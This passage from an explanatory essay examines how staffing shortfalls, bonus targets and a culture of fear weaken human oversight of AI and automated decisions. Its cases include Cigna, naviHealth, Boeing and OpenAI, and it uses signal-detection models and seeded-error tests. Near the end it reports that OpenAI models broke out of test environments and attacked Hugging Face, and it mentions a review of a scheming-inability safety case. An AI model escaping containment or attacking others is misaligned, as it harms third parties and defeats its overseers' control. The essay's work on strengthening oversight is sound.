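In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors signed off on denials in batches without opening patients' files. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If the account is right, the doctors could refuse a denial but hadn't seen the information they needed to decide which ones to refuse.

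At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of work. A later ProPublica article, reposted by the campaign group PNHP, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, a request to approve treatment in advance. One person quoted in the article recalled medical directors objecting that four minutes was too short to do a good job. Even at four minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, the work of nearly 60 full-time doctors for two months.

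Alan Muney, a former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. Reviewing a low-cost claim properly could cost more than paying it. Cigna had designed a process that needed very few reviewers, whereas Uber had taken reviewers away.

Appeals are a weak check on such a process, because Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. One doctor appealed the denial of his $350 vitamin D test, and an outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

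Cigna disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to describe PxDx as letting doctors reject claims without examining them. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate and said the process speeds up payments to doctors. On its website, Cigna says PxDx involves no algorithms or AI, covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and applies only after the patient has had the treatment. It says the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks and medical directors review the rest, but Cigna gives no figure for how long those reviews take.

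Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had not gone through PxDx. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge let claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed because Cigna's terms required a human doctor to assess medical need. In its reply to the complaint, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

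By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They had not yet asked the court to let them represent other policyholders, and the California court had not decided whether Cigna's reviews were lawful. A similar case was under way in Connecticut. Neither the reporting nor the lawsuit alleges that an insider set out to sabotage the reviews.

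### When AI produces more than people can check

AI systems can also leave a review team short-handed by producing more work for it. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, chief information and security officer at the financial technology company Infineo, says his company's AI tools can generate dozens of proposed code changes a day, each needing a person's approval. He expects that someone will eventually approve a pile of them just to get them done. He considers overwhelmed reviewers a bigger threat to ordinary organisations than AI agents that deliberately manipulate people.

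This is one manager's judgment, not a measurement. The problem is hard to spot because most of what reviewers see is fine, perhaps 99% of it, Garcia suggests. At that rate, someone who approved 40 changes a day without reading them would be right 99% of the time while letting through a bad one every two or three days.

One bad change can do serious damage before anyone reviews it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed faulty software in August 2012. The software, which was automated but not AI, sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. A review that began four hours later, as in the queue with four reviewers, would have come too late to prevent the loss.

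The same paper gives an idea of how much work a careful review takes. It reviews a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro model, which the company wrote itself. The six reviewers found concerns serious enough to affect what the safety case could be used for. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of full-time work for one person. Some of that time went on background reading, so a practised team might be faster, but a company that releases models often would still need several such teams.

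Garcia proposes having other AI agents check the output first and pick out what a person should see. In the eye clinic, a second program that halved the number of flagged scans to 25 an hour would let three reviewers keep the average wait to about 2.6 minutes. But the doctors would never see the scans it filtered out, and whoever set its threshold would control part of the doctors' epistemic access. The clinic would therefore have to check a random sample of the filtered-out scans.

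### Minimum staffing

A minimum staffing rule sets how many reviewers must be on duty for the system to run as usual. That number has to depend on the workload. Five reviewers can handle 50 flagged scans an hour, but if the rate rose to 60, the same five would be at full capacity and the queue would grow without limit.

The clinic also has to schedule more people than the minimum. If it schedules only the required five and each has a 5% chance of being absent, it will be short-staffed on about 23% of days. Scheduling six reduces that to about 3%. These figures assume that absences are independent, which they won't be during a flu outbreak.

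The rule achieves little if the clinic can break it without consequence. If the assistant's findings enter patients' records after a set time even if no doctor has checked them, a shortage of doctors removes oversight while the service appears to run normally. If the findings must wait for a doctor, the shortage delays patients instead. Delays can also harm patients, so doctors should check the most urgent scans first.

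Slowing the system down is often enough. With four reviewers, the clinic could postpone a fifth of its routine appointments, which would reduce the flagged scans to about 40 an hour and the average wait to about 4.9 minutes. If only three doctors came to work, the clinic might have to switch off the assistant for routine patients until more doctors arrived.

Tying output to review also reduces what an insider can gain by cutting staff. The business director who leaves posts empty would see appointments and income fall within days and have to explain why. Similarly, a strict rule of two operators per car would have prevented Uber from running more cars with the same staff.

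Reviewers may still rush to keep the system from slowing down, especially if their targets reward agreeing with it. The system should therefore also slow down when doctors catch too few of the planted errors, even if the queue is short. The business director shouldn't be able to change the staffing minimum alone, since it is meant to restrain her.

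## How can incentives change what overseers decide?

An overseer with enough time, accurate data and permission to act can still let errors through if she gains by agreeing with the AI system, even when nobody tells her to ignore a risk. Suppose the eye clinic's business director offers a bonus to every doctor who overrules the diagnostic assistant in fewer than 3% of cases. If the assistant is wrong about 5% of scans, a doctor who corrects every error can't earn the bonus. To earn it, she would have to let at least 21 of the 50 errors in every 1,000 scans pass.

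A target can have the same effect without a bonus if managers use it to decide whom to promote. Performance reviews are vaguer than targets, so a manager can mark a doctor down for slowness when the real complaint is how often she overrules the assistant. Paperwork can also discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make overseers more attentive, but they suggest that someone who must file a report after every override may let an error pass if she thinks she can't explain her decision well.

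Sometimes an overseer's own duties conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. If the manager can correct it only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, they can't do both well.

### Bribes and reward schemes

Ditz and colleagues describe a bribe as an offer of money, status or a similar benefit to someone who will serve the briber's goals. It is usually secret, and the person who accepts it knows they are breaking the rules. A reward scheme, by contrast, can apply openly to a whole team and be part of their normal pay.

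A doctor who takes €5,000 from a supplier to approve faulty findings knows that she has betrayed her patients. If her employer pays her the same amount as an "efficiency bonus" and tells her she is doing her job well, she may believe it. Punishment can also distort an overseer's intentions, through fear and silence, but overseers have less reason to complain about a bonus they like.

The usual defences against bribery don't help much here. Ditz and colleagues recommend training overseers to recognise undue influence and requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest, but a doctor has nothing to disclose about a bonus her employer designed. An investigator would learn more by finding out who proposed the scheme and how decisions changed after it began. If most doctors' overrule rates settle just below 3%, or fall at the end of each bonus period, the scheme is probably affecting their judgment.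 That wouldn't prove malice, since a director who only wanted to reduce waste might have designed the same scheme.

### How much evidence an overseer requires

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to analyse how people find errors in AI outputs. The theory describes how someone decides whether a signal is present when the evidence is uncertain. For an overseer, the signal is a wrong output. She can catch an error, miss one, intervene needlessly (a false alarm), or leave a good output alone.

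Sensitivity is how well an overseer tells good outputs from bad ones. Response bias is her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives. Her criterion, the amount of evidence she requires before intervening, measures this bias. A highly skilled doctor can therefore miss many errors because her criterion is too high.

Incentives can move an overseer's criterion because they change the consequences of each mistake for her. *Mistrust and negative self‐esteem*, a psychology paper that applies the theory to how people judge faces, describes response biases as sensitive to the harms and benefits of the different outcomes. Incentives may also reduce sensitivity. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poor motivation among the factors that can keep overseers from detecting the relevant cues.

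The best criterion depends on how much harm each mistake does. In a pharmacy, according to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a miss could lead to a dispensing error. Let C_FA be the cost of a needless intervention and C_M the cost of a missed error, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. After looking at an output, the doctor believes it is wrong with probability p. If she intervenes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. If she doesn't, it is p × C_M. She should therefore intervene when:

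p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_FA

Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

p > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_M)

The 1-in-21 threshold for stopping a faulty system follows from the same rule, with costs of 1 and 20.

### What a personal penalty does

Suppose 5% of the assistant's outputs are wrong, a needless intervention does 1 unit of harm, and a missed error does 19. The doctor should intervene when the probability of error exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%.

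We can work out how many errors she catches by assuming that she gives every output a suspicion score. The scores of correct outputs form a bell curve centred on 0, and those of wrong outputs form an equally wide curve centred on d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Her sensitivity is d′, the distance between the centres in standard deviations. If d′ is 2, the curves overlap, so some correct outputs look more suspicious to her than some wrong ones.

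Before she looks at an output, the odds that it is wrong are 5 to 95. A 5% threshold corresponds to the same odds, so she should intervene whenever wrong outputs are more likely than correct ones to produce the score she sees. The curves cross halfway between their centres, at a score of 1, so that is her criterion. About 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of correct ones score higher.

Now suppose the business director reduces her bonus for each needless intervention, and she minds the loss as much as 4 units of harm. A needless intervention now costs 5 in her calculation, and the threshold rises to 5 ÷ (5 + 19), or about 21%. To reach it, a score must be five times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. If L is that ratio, the criterion is:

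d′ ÷ 2 + ln(L) ÷ d′ = 1 + ln(5) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.80

Only about 58% of wrong outputs score above 1.80, so the doctor now misses about 42% of errors instead of 16%, even though she is as skilled as before.

The table applies the same calculation to 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The last column adds up the harm from both kinds of mistake, leaving out the doctor's own gains and losses.

| What the doctor gains or loses | Threshold | Errors caught | Needless interventions | Total harm |
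|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 42 | 151 | 301 |
| Loses 4 for each needless intervention | 21% | 29 | 34 | 435 |
| Loses 4 for every intervention, needed or not | 25% | 27 | 26 | 472 |
| Gains 19 for each error caught | 2.6% | 46 | 244 | 329 |

With a penalty for needless interventions, the doctor lets 21 errors through instead of 8, and the total harm rises by 44%. The penalty could still easily look like a success, because she intervenes about 63 times instead of 193, and 46% of her interventions are right instead of 22%. A bonus for catching errors also increases total harm, because the extra needless interventions do more harm than the few additional catches prevent.

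Real doctors don't calculate like this, and the exact figures depend on the assumed curves and on how much the doctor cares about her bonus. But if intervening would hurt her personally in any way, she has a reason to require more evidence before she does it.

Adding an opposing penalty for missed errors is a poor remedy, and dropping the first penalty would be much simpler. To bring the threshold back down to 5%, the doctor would have to lose 76 for each miss. If the clinic found only one miss in ten, she would have to lose 760 for each one it found.

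Someone also has to decide which interventions were needless. Langer and colleagues apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones and point out that this requires choosing a standard of fairness. If an overseer reports that a hiring tool is biased, a manager who prefers a looser standard can call her report a false alarm and reduce her bonus.

### NaviHealth's targets

A target of this kind has been central to a dispute in American health insurance. NaviHealth managed nursing-home care for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compared each patient with a database of 6 million others and predicted how long the patient would need to stay.

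Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a medical news outlet, investigated naviHealth in 2023, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints their articles. They report that case managers gathered each patient's records, ran the algorithm, and either pressed for more care or recommended ending payment. A physician at naviHealth made the final decision, so a case manager could challenge a prediction but couldn't overrule it alone.

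Internal documents set case managers a 2022 target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. For 2023, the target was less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, meeting the 2023 target meant keeping their combined stays under 101 days.

That left very little room for patients who recovered slowly. One case manager had 27 patients, and the algorithm predicted a 17-day stay for one of them. If all 27 had received the same prediction, the case manager would have had 459 days in total, with fewer than five to spare. One patient who needed another week would have exceeded that margin unless others left early. The 2023 target counted "short stays", including those of patients who soon went back to hospital, which would lower the total. The 2022 document didn't mention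 them, so the two targets may not be directly comparable.

Former case managers told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay goal, and paperwork deadlines. She blamed the late paperwork on her daily patient load.

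In 2021, employees had already complained that naviHealth was ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Several former employees found that the algorithm helped them understand what care a patient was likely to need, but they objected to managers treating its prediction as a deadline.

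UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care". It said medical directors decided when to deny coverage, using Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several measures, that the company did not apply it to individual patients, and that supervisors looked into why case managers missed it.

The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the evidence of how strictly managers enforced it comes mainly from a few former employees, most of them anonymous. None of this proves that managers wanted patients to go without care they needed. Shorter stays saved money, and many patients would rather recover at home. But a target based on total days counts a necessary extra day the same as a wasteful one, so it resembles the scheme in the table that penalises every intervention.

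### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in violation of the patients' insurance agreements (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). ACSH's *The AIgorithm That Said No* notes that the original complaint emphasised the algorithm, while the amended one focuses more on the lack of human oversight.

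In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let part of the case continue. Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025) explains that the surviving contract claims cover only breaches of the terms in the insurance plan's documents. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge granted at least part of the families' document requests in six of seven categories. UnitedHealth has to disclose how it built nH Predict, whether it designed the tool to replace doctors, and what savings motivated its purchase of naviHealth, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

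In August 2026 the families opposed UnitedHealth's request, made more than a year after the deadline, to add a new defence (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). By late September the court had not decided whether the families could represent other patients, and the case had not gone to trial.

The "90% error rate" that news coverage and social media posts often quote for nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would review the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. Even so, if an insurer pays only for the errors that patients appeal, it has little financial reason to reward its staff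 for catching the rest.

### Testing the effect of a reward

We can't tell from the naviHealth accounts how much the target itself changed decisions, because the company also gained a new owner and standardised its training. A randomised experiment could separate these effects. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, which reports an experiment on reviewing AI grading, explains that schoolwork is a useful setting because grading requires judgment, has real consequences, and lets researchers clearly observe whether people accept, revise or override the AI's advice.

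A clinic could test a pay scheme in a similar way. It would randomly split 40 doctors into two groups of 20 and have every doctor review the same 200 old scans, ten of them with findings known to be wrong. One group would receive a fixed fee, while the other would lose part of its fee for each needless intervention. With ten errors per doctor, each group would face 200 errors. Under the sensitivity and costs in the worked example, the fixed-fee group would catch about 168 of them and the other group about 115. A smaller gap might mean that the doctors cared less about the money than in the example. The experiment would not measure slower effects, such as what doctors learn from seeing who gets promoted.

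### Seeded test errors

A clinic can see how a bonus affects its doctors by adding old scans with known findings to their queue, as it might also do to check the effect of a staff cut. The doctors should know that these seeded tests take place but not which scans are tests, and the software has to keep test findings out of patients' records. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe how hard it is to choose between simple checklists that may not work and tests with real people that take a lot of resources. Seeded tests take more resources than a checklist, but they show whether doctors catch errors.

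The tests need to include correct findings as well as wrong ones. If the clinic counted only the errors a doctor caught, she could get a perfect score by overruling everything. Comparing how often she overrules wrong findings and correct ones also lets the clinic work out whether her sensitivity or her criterion has changed.

| Errors caught | Correct outputs overruled | d′ | Likely explanation |
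|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 16% | 2 | The original performance |
| 58% | 4% | 2 | Equally skilled, but she requires more evidence |
| 69% | 31% | 1 | She finds it harder to tell right from wrong |

A doctor whose results match the second row may have a bonus that discourages intervention, and more training probably wouldn't help. The third row could result from a bonus for speed, since a doctor who hurries may overlook signs of error. Tiredness or harder scans could produce the same pattern, so the clinic still has to investigate the cause.

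A small sample of seeded errors can mislead a clinic about how often a doctor catches errors. Suppose the clinic shows her 50 seeded errors and investigates if she catches 35 or fewer. If her true catch rate has fallen to 58%, the clinic has about a 97% chance of investigating. If her rate is still 84%, the chance is about 1%. Spreading the tests over several months keeps them from making errors seem much more common than they are.

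The business director shouldn't choose the scans, because errors that are easy to spot would make every doctor look good. Afterwards, each doctor should see which errors she missed. Sterz and colleagues suggest that practice with a system's errors can help people recognise them later.

If the clinic ties pay to test results, the scoring has to match the share of test findings that are wrong. In the worked example, a missed error does 19 times as much harm as a needless intervention, but correct outputs are also 19 times as common as wrong ones. If half the test findings are wrong, the clinic should therefore penalise both mistakes equally. Penalising a miss 19 times as heavily in that test would encourage the doctor to overrule far too many correct findings.

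### Who sets the overseers' pay

Seeded tests can reveal that a bonus is harmful, but the person who introduced it may not want to remove it. Somebody who doesn't gain from the assistant's output should therefore set the doctors' pay for oversight. If the business director's bonus depends on how many patients the clinic treats, she benefits whenever a doctor approves a finding quickly. A safety officer on a fixed salary at the chain that owns the clinic would have less reason to reward quick approval.

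The safety officer also needs control over promotions and performance reviews, because a doctor may care more about her next job than about this year's bonus. Oversight should have a fixed budget, so that the business director can't threaten to cut it whenever the doctors overrule too many findings.

A safety officer may have the opposite bias, because he could lose his job over a serious missed error but faces no penalty for a needless intervention. He might then reward doctors for overruling the assistant too often, which would make patients wait longer. The clinic should judge him on the harm from both kinds of mistake, using seeded tests that neither he nor the business director selects.

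## How does fear stop overseers from acting and reporting?

Fear can change an overseer's decisions without a bonus scheme that makes one choice pay better than another, because people draw their own conclusions from what happened to a colleague. Ditz and colleagues use the term "positive punishment" for a malicious insider deliberately creating a culture of fear. The term comes from psychology, where it means discouraging a behaviour by adding something unpleasant after it.

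### How one punishment affects a whole team

Suppose a doctor at the eye clinic reports that the assistant is missing a disease, and a month later the medical director moves her to the night shift. The director has threatened nobody else, but the other doctors have seen what may happen to people who report faults. They will probably want more evidence before reporting one, just as a penalty for needless interventions would raise their threshold for intervening.

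Overseers are likely to overestimate the danger of reporting, because news of a punishment travels further than news of a report that went well. Suppose doctors across a chain of clinics file 20 reports a year. Two lead to punishment for the doctor who filed them, and 18 lead to a quiet correction. If everyone hears about both punishments but only two of the corrections, reporting seems to go wrong half the time, when it actually goes wrong 10% of the time. The chain can reduce this error by telling staff what came of each report, if the person who filed it agrees.

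A director who has frightened a team may never have to punish anyone, because nobody gives her a reason to. A clean disciplinary record can therefore mean either that people feel safe or that they have stopped reporting problems. The number of reports is more informative. If the chain received only 8 in the year after the doctor's transfer, a count that low would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time, assuming that reports are independent. Reports may also have fallen because the assistant improved, so the chain should check whether doctors still overrule it as often as before.

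### Fear of punishment and the belief that nothing will change

A doctor may keep quiet because she expects punishment or because she expects nobody to act on her report. In a simple model, she reports a fault when the chance that her report works, multiplied by how much she values the repair, exceeds the chance of punishment multiplied by how much it would harm her. The table uses assumed values of 10 for the repair and 50 for the harm.

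| Her situation | Chance the report works | Chance of punishment | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does she report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports usually work and punishment is rare | 60% | 10% | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| She has seen a colleague punished | 60% | 20% | 6 | 10 | No |
| She has seen reports ignored | 20% | 10% | 2 | 5 | No |
| Reports are ignored, but a law protects her | 20% | 5% | 2 | 2.5 | No |

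In the last row, the law halves her risk of punishment, but she still doesn't report. She would accept up to a 12% chance of punishment if reports worked 60% of the time, but only 4% if they worked 20% of the time. So an employer that responds properly to reports also makes its staff harder to scare out of reporting.

### Losing the intervention and losing the report

A frightened doctor may still correct the assistant's reading of a scan but not report the error. In the earlier example of the altered manual, the assistant misread the scans of about two very short-sighted patients a month at one clinic. If the chain has 12 similar clinics, that makes 24 errors a month. A doctor who corrects her own two and tells nobody leaves the other 22 to colleagues who have no reason to look for them.

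Fear can also lead an overseer to report a fault but not act on it. A doctor might report the fault to protect herself, then approve the assistant's findings because overruling them annoys the director. Her colleagues learn of the fault, but her own patients are still misdiagnosed.

The clinic can look for unreported faults by comparing its log of overrides with its incident reports. If doctors have overruled the assistant 30 times for one group of patients and nobody has filed a report about that group, someone should ask why. The doctors may be afraid to report, or the reporting form may take 40 minutes to fill in.

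### Where fear becomes coercion

Coercion takes away a doctor's self-control but leaves her wanting to protect her patients, whereas a culture of fear may change what she wants.

A rough test of whether a doctor has been coerced or her intentions have changed is what she would do if the threat disappeared. A coerced doctor would go back to overruling wrong findings the next day, but one whose intentions have changed might keep approving them long after the director had left, because she has lost the habit of checking.

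The first condition can turn into the second. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) quotes a man in information systems who raised a concern about some policies. His employer told him to shut up and that he was becoming a troublemaker. He said he would have pursued the matter but couldn't afford to risk his job. The experience had put him in "a detached mode, making me a 'yes man'".

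The severity of the threat also matters. Almost anyone would give in to a threat against their family, but few people would call the threat of a bad shift coercion. For a doctor whose visa depends on her job, the threat of dismissal is somewhere in between. Where coercion begins affects who is responsible, because Sterz and colleagues' account excuses a doctor who has lost self-control but not one who merely wants to avoid trouble.

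The remedy also depends on whether overseers still want to report problems. Ditz and colleagues recommend secure whistleblowing channels and procedures for escalating reports of attempted coercion. These measures help a doctor who is looking for a way to speak up much more than a team that no longer wants to.

### Research on employee silence

Milliken and her co-authors interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. The employees worked in finance, consulting, advertising, pharmaceuticals and other industries, and had been in their current jobs for four years on average. Of the 40, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

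Most people gave more than one reason for staying silent. Twelve feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and eleven feared damaging a relationship they relied on. Ten thought speaking would make no difference, and nine feared retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion. The last two counts differ by only one person in a small study, so we can't tell which reason is more common. Both reasons seem common, and people seem to worry at least as much about losing goodwill as about losing their jobs. A law against unfair dismissal would not prevent a loss of goodwill, such as colleagues leaving someone out of meetings.

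Fourteen people had kept quiet about how their organisation worked or performed, which is the category closest to a fault in an AI system. A man at a non-profit said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything".

The interviews also support the idea that punishing one person deters others. Of the 34 interviewees who had felt unable to speak up, 26 said their colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some stayed silent because of their own experience, and others because of what they had seen happen to somebody else. A woman in financial services knew that a colleague had already complained to the boss and been told to expect nothing more, so she concluded that complaining would achieve nothing and only harm her own reputation.

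The 85% can't be taken as a rate for all workplaces, because the sample was small and consisted of volunteers from one university. The interviewers also asked about any occasion in the person's current job, so one incident in several years was enough to count. People explaining their own silence may prefer a reason that reflects well on them.

Later work tested whether feeling powerless keeps employees from speaking up. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. They found that people who felt they had little power were more likely to stay silent. According to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*, the effect was much smaller when employees saw their supervisor as open to their views.

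Surveys and experiments are useful together because they have different weaknesses. In a survey, silence might cause the feeling of powerlessness rather than result from it, and an experiment can rule this out. But the surveys cover people with careers at stake, unlike volunteers in a laboratory. For the eye clinic, the result suggests that the medical director's reaction to a junior doctor's first complaint could matter more than the complaints procedure.

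### Boeing's survey of its safety representatives

The FAA lets some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, approve parts of an aircraft's design. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to act for the FAA. They are in much the same position as an overseer whose employer profits from the system she watches.

Boeing surveyed these representatives in November 2016, when it was seeking approval for the 737 MAX. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft, more than 520 people took part, and 39% of the representatives who responded believed they had experienced undue pressure, 80% of them more than once. In their comments, they mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of having two roles. A whistleblower gave the committee the results.

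Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* reports that the survey used the phrase "potential undue pressure". That could include a manager's impatient email as well as an order to approve an unsafe part, so we can't tell from the 39% how many people faced serious pressure. Bloomberg adds that the survey covered staff working on a range of airliners, so it doesn't measure pressure on the MAX alone. It also can't show whether anyone approved something they shouldn't have.

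*From WSJ*, a Wall Street Journal article that someone reposted on a pilots' forum, reports that 29% of the survey's respondents were "concerned about consequences if I report potential undue pressure". When a congressional hearing asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the survey in 2019, he emphasised that 97% understood the process for reporting such pressure. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 26% knew how to report pressure and were still worried about doing it.

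Boeing's chief engineer told the same hearing that Boeing regularly trained managers in how to treat the representatives, and that the FAA had audited the company's response and agreed with it.

The 29% may be too low, since a person who is afraid to report pressure may also be afraid to admit it in a survey. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking each person to toss a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly, so no one can tell whether a particular "yes" is true. If 65% say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 15 from the half who answered honestly, so the true share is about 30%. With 500 people, the margin of error is roughly 8 percentage points. The method would be useless in a clinic with ten doctors, so someone from outside would have to talk to them.

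Boeing also gave its staff reason to think that speaking up was useless. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the MAX assembly plant, raised serious safety concerns with senior management in June 2018, four months before the first crash, according to a letter to colleagues from DeFazio and Larsen, who led the congressional investigation. He later wrote to the chief executive, the company's lawyers and, in February 2019, every member of the board. The board never replied, and the second MAX crashed less than three weeks after he wrote to them.

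The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described contributed to either crash. Muilenburg testified that Boeing had looked into Pierson's concerns and reported back to him, but Pierson says he never heard anything. None of this shows that Boeing punished Pierson, but employees can be discouraged from reporting even without punishment. A colleague who heard that a senior manager had written to the entire board and received no answer could reasonably conclude that her own report would achieve even less.

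### OpenAI's exit terms and its employees' warnings

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the promise was for life and that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned by refusing to sign in 2024. OpenAI backed down that year after media coverage.

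These terms could deter reporting rather than intervention, because people who have left the company can no longer stop a model. Former employees can often speak more freely than current ones because they have no job to lose, but under these terms they could lose their shares. That threat could keep them quiet even if OpenAI never took anyone's shares. Current employees who knew of the terms could also expect to face the same choice when they left.

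In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter about such restrictions. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

In a more recent case, warnings had no effect. The New York Times reported in September 2026, in an article reprinted by DT Next, that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months earlier to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. Its models later broke out of their test environments and attacked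 the AI company Hugging Face, among others.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. The Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, saw the messages, but its account of how executives handled other warnings relies on unnamed employees.

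The emails are evidence that people knew about a weakness in monitoring and said so, but they don't show that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. The case resembles the third row of the table above, in which a doctor has seen reports ignored. The article describes no threat or punishment, so this is not a case of deliberate intimidation.

Outside researchers had similar trouble. When the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI in July how it had broken in, the company's head of information security wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September a report from the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, sat in OpenAI's official programme until one of the foundation's researchers directly contacted the head of information security and friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the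 bug. An employee who heard this might well conclude that the official channel works only for people who have friends at the company.

### Legal protection for people who report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of companies that train the most powerful AI models. The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. Its AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill, has not yet passed.

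| | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| EU whistleblower directive | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | An internal channel, a national authority or the AI Office |
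| US federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law on AI, and a failure to respond to a specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or a superior |

California's law doesn't cover a contractor who tests models, or an engineer who comes across a problem but whose job doesn't involve safety incidents. It also wouldn't protect the eye clinic's doctors, because their employer uses AI but doesn't develop it. The EU directive could protect them once the AI Act's rules for such systems apply. The directive's protection for people who report breaches of the Act began in August 2026, well after the AI Office opened its reporting channel.

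The federal bill would fill part of the gap that the 13 employees described. Its definition of a violation includes a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and the bill was still pending in early November.

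Another bill that could affect California's protections is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report incidents. The office of one of the lawmakers behind the bill says it would move frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). It is unclear whether employees would keep the rights they have under SB 53.

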